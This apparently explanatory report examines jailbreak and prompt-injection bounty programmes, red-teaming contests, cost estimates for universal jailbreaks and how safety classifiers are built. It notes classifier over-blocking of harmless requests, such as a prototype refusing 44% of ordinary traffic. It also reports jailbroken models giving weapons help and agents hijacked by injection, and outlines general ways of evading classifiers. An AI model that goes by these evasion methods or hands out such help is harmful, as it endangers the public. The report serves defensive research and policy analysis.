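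The amount Google pays depends on the product as well as the harm. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) reports that the company pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for reports of rogue actions in flagship products such as Search, Gemini and Gmail. Google also pays for reports of data leaks, theft of a model's parameters and attacks that deny other people the use of an AI service.

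When the Future of Life Institute compared companies in July 2025, Meta paid bounties only for privacy and security problems, such as a way of extracting training data from a model. Meta still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. So did SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which asks people to email problems with its models to a safety address.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, which pays nothing for reports, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. The case is serious, though it is only one and the account comes from a critic of the system.

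Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that when a company documents a danger in its product, the record could later help someone prove negligence. This incentive is plausible, but nothing in the SpaceXAI case shows that it caused the company's silence, which could also have resulted from an understaffed safety team.

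### What the companies have paid

The largest advertised rewards are a poor guide to what finders usually earn. Quinn reported Bugcrowd figures from around the launch of the safety bounty in 2026, when OpenAI's security programme had paid for 417 reports since it opened and its recent average payment was $590.95. In the programme's first days in 2023, the average was more than twice that. The November increase should raise the average, but a typical finder will still earn a small fraction of $172,000.

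The safety bounty had paid for two reports at that point, at an average of $500 each. When *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the bounty had paid for six, and the average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post gives three possible explanations for these figures. OpenAI's agents may already be fairly robust, too few researchers may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be defining valid reports narrowly to save money. The first is the most likely, according to the post, but outsiders can't easily tell them apart because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why.

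SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams in a public jailbreak challenge, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Much less is public about the private biology programmes. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it was doubling its reward, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000. The increase could mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI wanted to attract more skilled people. These explanations have different implications for safety, and the NDA prevents participants from helping outsiders choose between them.

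### Should a finder ever be free to speak?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to how long participants must stay silent. Anthropic's biology programme bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in these programmes cannot set a deadline or publish after a fix, as the researcher who found the Pixel flaw could, so the public may never learn how long a fix took or whether the company attempted one.

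The companies have a good reason to want some secrecy. An ordinary user can immediately paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot, whereas exploiting a software flaw often takes further technical work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and think it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it.

Companies also have a reason to keep the prompts and the dangerous answers private after a fix, because a slightly altered version of the jailbreak may still work, and the original may work on a competitor's model. But that doesn't justify stopping a researcher from then saying that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the company took to block it. Such a statement would give an attacker little help and would show the public how well the company responds.

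The NDAs may also prevent a finder from warning other developers. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models could be especially useful to an attacker, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant may report one to a second company. Anthropic is more generous in its Responsible Disclosure Policy, where it promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other services and asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation.

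Anthropic allows publication of cyber jailbreaks but forbids it for biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, and the timing supports them, since the company opened the cyber channel after the US government had intervened over Fable 5. But the two dangers also differ. Anthropic endorses the security community's long-standing view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to repair. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, which could justify stricter secrecy about the contents of a biological jailbreak, though again not indefinite secrecy about its existence.

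A second objection is that each company grades the jailbreaks it receives, often by criteria it does not disclose. Developers like to report that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He says that even with those contacts, the companies dispute the severity of its findings and decide on their own when to fix the problems.

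Companies can disclose some of the criteria they use to judge jailbreaks, though they might reasonably worry that detailed criteria for a biological weapons jailbreak would show attackers which answers are most valuable. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, in May 2025 Anthropic's form for reporting universal jailbreaks included a question that a successful submission had to get the model to answer. Anthropic has also published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

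The complaint that testing periods are too short is weaker than it was. Anthropic's May 2025 bounty lasted only about a week and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty about three months, but OpenAI's biology programme now has no announced end date. Researchers still have to be accepted into a programme, and someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak without having joined one may have no paid way to report it.

Google rejects jailbreak bounties because, it says, fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to report them through the product itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that Google may take no action. Neither channel lets the user explain a general method for getting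 past the safeguards, which an engineer would need to know about a universal jailbreak.

Google may still be right that some problems take years to solve. That is a reason to set modest expectations for a fix, and perhaps to pay for only the most serious reports, but not to make people submit evidence of a dangerous jailbreak with the same button others use to complain about an offensive joke.

Restrictive terms may also drive away the people a company most needs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, from users who objected to the NDA in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one who was interested in the subject but thought the NDA was a lot to ask. Such comments are poor evidence of how many skilled researchers stay away. But the risk is real, because researchers who lose patience with a company sometimes publish what they find, as one independent researcher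 recently did with six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat that case as a warning about vendors that threaten researchers or break commitments to them.

### Safe harbour and a shared place to report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. Researchers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They could also inform governments and any other company whose model was vulnerable. Each developer would publish criteria clear enough for an expert to tell whether a jailbreak qualified as severe. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent specialist. The company could overrule the specialist only with a senior executive's approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics.

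None of this protects people who get into trouble for testing a model. Testing for harmful answers can break a developer's usage rules, and the usual promises of safe harbour may not apply. In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the policy, but places adversarial testing of models outside its scope. The company welcomes jailbreak reports by email, but the policy doesn't clearly extend the safe harbour to the people who send them.

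*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise good-faith researchers broader protection, covering account suspensions as well as legal action. A suspension can stop independent research without a lawsuit, because the researcher loses access to the model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, added proposals for standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to all the developers concerned.

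It is hard to protect researchers without giving attackers an excuse, because a researcher's request for help with a weapon looks much like an attacker's to a classifier. Companies could limit safe harbour to people who register beforehand, but that would bring back some of the selection that critics dislike. Companies may also be reluctant for financial reasons, since *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* found that offering safe harbour can reduce a firm's payoff.

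In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. Researchers who had verified their identity could send it jailbreaks at any time of year. Its staff would grade each report by a common standard, and specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. The companies would have a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish an account of it. They would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would release figures on how often jailbreaks occurred, how severe they were and how long each model's developer took to respond.

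A clearinghouse would spare researchers from reporting the same jailbreak to several companies, and it would take grading away from the people with the most reason to be lenient. It would need excellent security, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be very attractive to thieves. Its independence might also suffer if the companies could withdraw their funding after an embarrassing report.

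Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, although outsiders don't know how much they use the arrangement. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which can then contact the developers. People can use the tool to report flaws without first joining a company's programme, but they aren't paid for their reports and developers don't have to respond.

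### Who will read all the reports?

An open channel also attracts people with nothing useful to report. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw since 2022. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and said the vast majority weren't valid, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027. Reports about the software supply chain remain eligible, and the separate bounty for AI products stays open.

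Google had first tried a milder remedy in March 2026, when it began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some of the AI-written reports explained in detail how to trigger bugs that couldn't happen. Others identified real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. The second kind probably takes more work to reject, because an engineer has to follow the whole program to discover that the mistake is harmless.

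The curl project had already ended its bounty. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) lists Intel and HackerOne among the others that have suspended paid programmes. Intel's had offered up to $150,000. Anthropic's security bounty remains open, but the company requires a working demonstration and reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI.

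AI has also found many real vulnerabilities. Keverenge reports that one of Google's own agents found more than 500 flaws of a common type in the company's web applications, and that other agents prevent hundreds of vulnerabilities in its infrastructure every month. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, warned that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by the vulnerabilities AI models were finding, both inside and outside the company, and that this was affecting Android security fixes. If so, stricter rules for outsiders will solve only part of the problem, because they reduce the time spent reading bad reports but don't speed up repairs of real flaws.

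Jailbreak reports are also hard to check because a model can give useless instructions that sound confident. An engineer can confirm a software bug by running a demonstration of it, but running a jailbreak shows only that the model answered. An expert may then have to decide whether the answer is correct and would help an attacker.

The private biology programmes avoid much of this work. Applicants have relevant experience, and everyone attempts the same questions, so the company can prepare a marking scheme in advance. Anyone can send reports to Anthropic's cyber channel, but it pays nothing, which removes the main reason to send junk. None of the six programmes in the table guarantees a reward to any member of the public who finds a dangerous jailbreak.

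Critics who want a permanent, paid and public channel therefore need a way to limit bad reports. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests letting a language model grade submissions, and proposes a test environment where people without credentials could prove their skill. Automatic grading might work well for a fixed set of questions, but it is riskier for reports of a new kind of attack, which are the ones a company most needs to catch. A refundable deposit would discourage careless submissions but would probably also discourage some good researchers, as in the model of Oyama and colleagues.

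## What have paid attackers found, and do the flaws run out?

Gal-Or and colleagues assume that testing lowers the chance that a severe flaw remains in a product at release. If it didn't, delaying a launch would not make the product safer, with or without a bounty. Security researchers argued for years over whether this assumption held even for ordinary software, and the difficulties they ran into also make it hard to tell whether jailbreaks are getting rarer.

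### Do software flaws run out?

Many users take months to install a patch, so publishing a flaw exposes them to attackers who had never heard of it. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, pointed out that this harm achieves nothing if no attacker would have found the flaw anyway. Reporting a flaw reduces the expected losses only if

*q*(*S* + *P*) > *P*

Here *q* is the chance that an attacker would later find the flaw independently, *S* is the harm from secret attacks before anyone discloses it, and *P* is the harm from attacks after disclosure.

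If a product has few flaws, researchers and attackers are likely to find the same ones, so *q* is high. If the supply of flaws is almost endless, *q* is low, and removing one hardly affects what attackers can find. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that the supply was shrinking. If it was, reports of flaws in one version of a product should become less frequent as that version ages. The data covered Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 known flaws each. None of the four showed a clear decline. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999.

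Rescorla couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, but with so few flaws per product, the tests could easily have missed a real decline. These results therefore didn't show that flaws never run out.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered with more precise data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced each of 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, to the version that introduced it. When the study period began in 1998, 87 of the flaws were already in the code. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the old flaws by the end of the period.

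That estimate implies that about 42 old flaws were still in OpenBSD after seven and a half years of searching. There were far fewer than at the start, but the chance that at least one remained was still close to 100%. New code had also added 53 known flaws. Testing a large product can therefore make flaws much scarcer and still be unlikely to remove them all.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both products became less vulnerable as they aged, although newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. On balance, the evidence suggests that software flaws become scarcer over time, at least in products whose developers work to remove them.

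The main weakness of all these counts is that nobody recorded how hard people were searching. Rescorla suggested that discoveries may rise at first because more people start to use a product and look for its flaws. Likewise, reports about OpenBSD might have fallen partly because researchers lost interest in its older code. Recent results from AI tools show how much effort matters. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 2,500 disclosures of software flaws in July 2026, about five times the record before Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Software quality presumably didn't fall that much, so many of those flaws had probably existed for years.

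Ozment and Schechter suggested that the cost of finding a flaw might measure security better than the number of reports. Reports can fall because a product has improved or because people have stopped looking, but the cost of finding the next flaw should rise only if the product has improved. They had no good source of such prices in 2006, but researchers have begun to produce them for jailbreaks.

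### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Researchers can also estimate *q* directly by counting how often two people find the same flaw independently, as happened with the Pixel lock screen. Ozment (2005) made an early attempt and found evidence that hunting for flaws is useful to society, but didn't consider it conclusive.

Two larger studies in 2017 produced different estimates. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart) examined about 200 exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such flaws each year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris) examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. The difference in samples probably explains part of the gap, because people who stockpile exploits prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while popular browsers attract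 many researchers.

In Rescorla's inequality, a *q* of 5.7% means that secret attacks would have to do about 17 times as much damage as the attacks that follow disclosure for reporting a flaw to be worthwhile. At 20%, they would have to do four times as much. But a flaw can stay in a product for much longer than a year. If outsiders find 5.7% of flaws each year, the chance that someone finds a given flaw within ten years is about 44%, and secret attacks then need to do only 1.3 times as much damage. Automatic updates further strengthen the case for reporting because they leave fewer people exposed after disclosure. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once.

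A comparable rate would be hard to calculate for jailbreaks, because it isn't clear when two differently worded attacks count as the same flaw. But attackers do reuse jailbreaks, and finding a flaw reduces the supply only if someone then fixes it. FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field that FAR.AI tested.

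### What does it mean when nobody wins a bounty?

Bounties and contests can show that a universal jailbreak exists, since one success is enough. Failed attempts don't rule one out, and the results give only a rough idea of how much effort it takes to find one.

In 2024, Anthropic ran the first large test of its safety classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers. It invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on the task over about two months, but nobody won the prize.

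If every hour of searching had the same small chance of producing a winning jailbreak, then after 3,000 hours without success, one could be roughly 95% confident that finding one takes more than 1,000 hours on average. That is a meaningful achievement for a defender, but the average could still be just over 1,000 hours or far longer, or there could be no winning jailbreak to find.

Even this conclusion is shaky, because searchers differ in skill. A few talented people usually account for many of the best attacks, and a bounty may fail to attract them. The prize also wasn't especially tempting. If one participant had won the full $15,000, the group would have averaged about $5 an hour. Someone who already had a powerful jailbreak might have preferred to keep it, and an attack that got seven of the ten answers would not have won, though those answers might still have been dangerous.

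Anthropic then opened an updated version to the public for a week in February 2025. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, reported that 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. The four winning teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and the other two combined several narrower jailbreaks.

Equally strong safeguards could have produced both results by chance, so the results don't establish that the safeguards had become much weaker since 2024. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, a group that searches for 3,000 hours has about a 44% chance of finding nothing. Anthropic had also adjusted the updated version to block fewer harmless requests, because the 2024 prototype had blocked too many. That change may have helped attackers, but a single week of results isn't enough to separate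 its effect from chance or the arrival of more skilled participants.

The same caution applies to any bounty that ends without a winner. The result means most when many capable people searched for a long time, the prize was worth their effort, and the target was the system customers use. A company that announces only that nobody won leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the claim.

### Contests to hijack agents

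Gray Swan, a security company, runs the largest public contests of this kind on a platform called the Arena. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes.

In the first contest, people competed to jailbreak chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled that contestants often broke open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

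The contests later moved to agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 of the attempts, about 3%, succeeded. But an attacker can try again, and for most of the forbidden actions, nearly all the agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest prize fund so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI contributed $300,000 for a contest on prompt injection. The company released new scenarios each week until 2 November. It required a person to direct each agent under test and ran the agents in simulated environments so that a successful attack couldn't do real damage.

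Fredrikson told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to attempt them. The best contestant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep them interested. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to work on private tests.

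This is the same problem as with the OpenBSD data. If capable searchers leave as attacks become harder, the number of successful attacks will fall faster than the number of weaknesses. Part of that decline would still reflect a real improvement in security, since malicious attackers need the same skills. But attackers with a strong financial motive won't lose interest as readily as hobbyists, so a contest with few successful attacks may make a model look safer than it is.

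Another contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Alongside the contest, Gray Swan reports totals of 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants broke anything.

The average success rate is close to the one in the 2025 agent contest, but that doesn't mean security hasn't improved, because the contests used different tasks and models, and a few weak models can raise an average considerably. The range between models is more informative. At these rates, an attacker would need about nine attempts per success against the weakest model and more than 300 against the strongest. Each success is also only a single break, which is much less than a universal jailbreak.

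### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute has the longest record of searching for universal jailbreaks. Its researchers have worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, reporting attacks and helping to fix them. Davies, whose team does this work, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that over two years they had found a universal jailbreak for every model they tested.

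The effort needed had risen, though. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew. The later one took more than seven hours, over 40 times as long.

Davies called time a rough measure, and it can make a model look easier or harder to break than it is. A model that takes a professional team seven hours to break might take a newcomer weeks, and the newcomer might never succeed. The team also kept improving its methods, so the hours probably understate how hard the later model was to break. But seven hours is not much of an obstacle for a criminal group or a government, and Davies expected attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods.

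Progress has also been uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get around the safeguards on biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. The time also varied among different companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had improved much less because an attacker can remove their safeguards.

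Davies attributed the gains to deliberate work by the companies, such as adding classifiers. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, which suggests that intelligence alone does little to help a model recognise an attack. If Davies is right, a company can't expect its next model to be secure without such work, and one that neglects its safeguards will fall behind even if its models are excellent.

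### What does a jailbreak cost?

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) tested the main models of four companies with the same attacks and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them. They picked 1,000 combinations at random by computer, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. The full test set had 72 requests for help in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried every combination on eight requests per field, then tested the promising ones on 24 more, and ran only those that passed both rounds on the full set. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests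 in a field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search | Estimated cost of finding the first one, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,200 | None found; over $14,200 |
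| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,200 | None found; over $14,200 |

The last column leaves out biology for Grok and Gemini because the random search found no universal jailbreak there for either model. Its figures come from a more detailed calculation, which multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per combination and the number of combinations an attacker would have to try. The calculation also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are less useful to an attacker than ten different tricks. The headline finding that two models broke for under $300 is based on the simpler average. By the more detailed method, breaking Gemini costs slightly more than $300, and an attacker who skipped the cheap first round of screening might spend as much as $6,200. The ranking of the models stays the same either way.

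All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone who had to write it first would spend much more, mostly in time, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The $14,200 figure for Claude and GPT is a minimum cost, not the price at which either would break. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, it is unlikely that more than about three in 1,000 would work, and FAR.AI converted that limit into a minimum cost. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher minimum. FAR.AI gives the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology. It reflects where the search stopped, so it can't be used to tell which of these models is hardest to break.

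The test probably makes the weak models look slightly better than they are. FAR.AI scored the answers with an automated judge. Compared with human judgements on 600 answers, the judge missed about 24% of successful attacks and counted only 2.3% of failed ones as successes. The expert also didn't tailor the attacks to any particular model. However, the team checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the apparent successes may have given an attacker incorrect information.

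In the two weak models, random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same fields. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively, rather than finding different ones. If that is generally true, separate attackers will often find similar jailbreaks, and fixing the ones that one attacker reports should hinder the others. A bounty would then be more valuable than if everyone found something different.

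The results also suggest that much of the remaining danger is avoidable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that every weakness the team found has known defences that other developers already use. Newer models are also not always more secure. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

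### The same model held and broke

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. However, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed to lose none of its ability. OpenAI said it had reproduced these attacks and taken measures against them before release.

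The difference is probably due mainly to how the testers worked. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because they cost too much to run across so many requests, though they expected these to work better against strong safeguards. The institute's specialists could presumably learn from each failure. They were also testing versions that OpenAI hadn't finished repairing, so their success doesn't prove that the released model was equally easy to break.

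Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and described it as the most recent such discovery in an advanced model. They didn't say who found it or when. They may have meant the institute's attacks or a separate jailbreak found after release. Only a separate discovery would show that the version on sale was still vulnerable after OpenAI's repairs.

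OpenAI itself used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue after the launch. Even at $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000, or 14 times the top reward in its biology programme. A company that searches on this scale isn't relying mainly on a bounty to find flaws, but it may still value outsiders because they try things that its own methods overlook.

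OpenAI also said that its safeguards against cyber misuse blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This is good evidence that casual misuse has become harder. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because OpenAI can learn little from blocked attempts about the ones its safeguards miss.

### Have safeguards raised the cost?

The evidence shows that safeguards have made jailbreaks harder for some companies' models and some kinds of request, but have not eliminated them. The institute's increase from ten minutes to seven hours is the clearest measurement over time, and FAR.AI's prices show a similar gap between strong and weak models. However, Anthropic's public challenge produced a universal jailbreak within a week, and specialists have kept finding universal jailbreaks in well-defended models.

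The claim fails for models whose developers have invested less. In July 2026, jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were plentiful and cheap, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely resisted them. When several models can perform a task, an attacker can choose the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. Strong safeguards therefore protect the public most when a model can do something dangerous that its weaker competitors can't.

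A jailbreak can be much harder to find than to use. One person may spend hundreds of hours finding a jailbreak and then publish it, after which anyone can copy it until the developer blocks it. The difficulty of finding jailbreaks therefore offers lasting protection only if developers learn about new ones quickly and respond to them.

Automation could again lower the cost of finding flaws. FAR.AI's random search needed no human insight once the software existed, and it found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. As AI systems get better at designing attacks, searches that took experts seven hours may become cheap to run in large numbers. Defenders can use the same tools, as OpenAI does, and have the advantage of searching before release. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

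### The models released since September 2026

Jailbreaks still sometimes work on the newest models. Gray Swan tests each new release with a standard set of jailbreaks that draws on attacks from its contests. The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Released | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
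| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with a biological weapon would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that blocks an attack once will often block it again, so the attacker would probably need more attempts. Repeated failures may also alert the company and lose the attacker an account. One harmful answer is also far less than a universal jailbreak, and these percentages don't show the price of one.

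A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that tries to account for this. The index combines four public tests with a new one on common jailbreak techniques, and credits models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. If a company reports only how many attacks its model blocked, the model may have achieved that result by also refusing ordinary customers' harmless requests.

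## How is a jailbreak fixed, and what does the fix cost?

Google's engineers could test their Pixel lock screen fix by repeating the five steps in the bug report. Each phone remained vulnerable until its owner installed the update.

To fix a jailbreak, a company's engineers first reproduce the attack, which may take many attempts. Because there is no faulty command to rewrite, they then change the model, or a classifier that guards it, so that a whole family of requests becomes less likely to succeed. Finally, they test the reported prompt, reworded versions of it and a large sample of harmless requests, since the change can affect all of them. If the company runs the model on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once.

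A model fix can reach users faster than a software patch, but it is less certain to work. Engineers can show that the reported prompt now fails in nearly every attempt, but not that every rewording of it will fail. Software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### How a classifier decides what to block

Many quick fixes change a safety classifier and leave the model unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first ones. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and to block, such as ways to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each category. The team added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and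 trained two classifiers on the results. One checked the user's request, and the other read the model's answer as it was produced and could stop it partway through.

A classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the company chooses a threshold above which to block. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day. These invented numbers show what might happen at three thresholds:

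| Block scores above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 2 | 10,000 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 800 more harmless ones, or 40 harmless requests for each harmful one. Lowering it to 0.5 stops only eight more harmful requests and blocks another 9,000 harmless ones, or more than 1,100 for each harmful one. Even at the most lenient threshold, most of the people the classifier blocks have done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are rare.

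Sharma and colleagues handled this trade-off by capping false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, and choosing the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. On one public collection of chatbot conversations, for instance, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate in longer exchanges by no more than half a percentage point.

Anthropic sets its thresholds to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A weak jailbreak may then unlock only requests in this margin, such as routine debugging, and nothing dangerous.

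Moving the classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Retraining the classifier can reduce both if it learns to tell harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and borderline requests, but didn't publish how many either version missed.

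### What the blocking costs

The prototype that nobody fully broke in Anthropic's 2024 bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version, limited to chemical weapons, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and blocked more than 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic, so wider coverage seems to have increased false positives.

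Attackers later found two weaknesses in this design. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

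Screening in two stages reduced the compute needed. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It takes almost no extra compute because it uses numbers the model has already produced. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined both scores to decide what to block.

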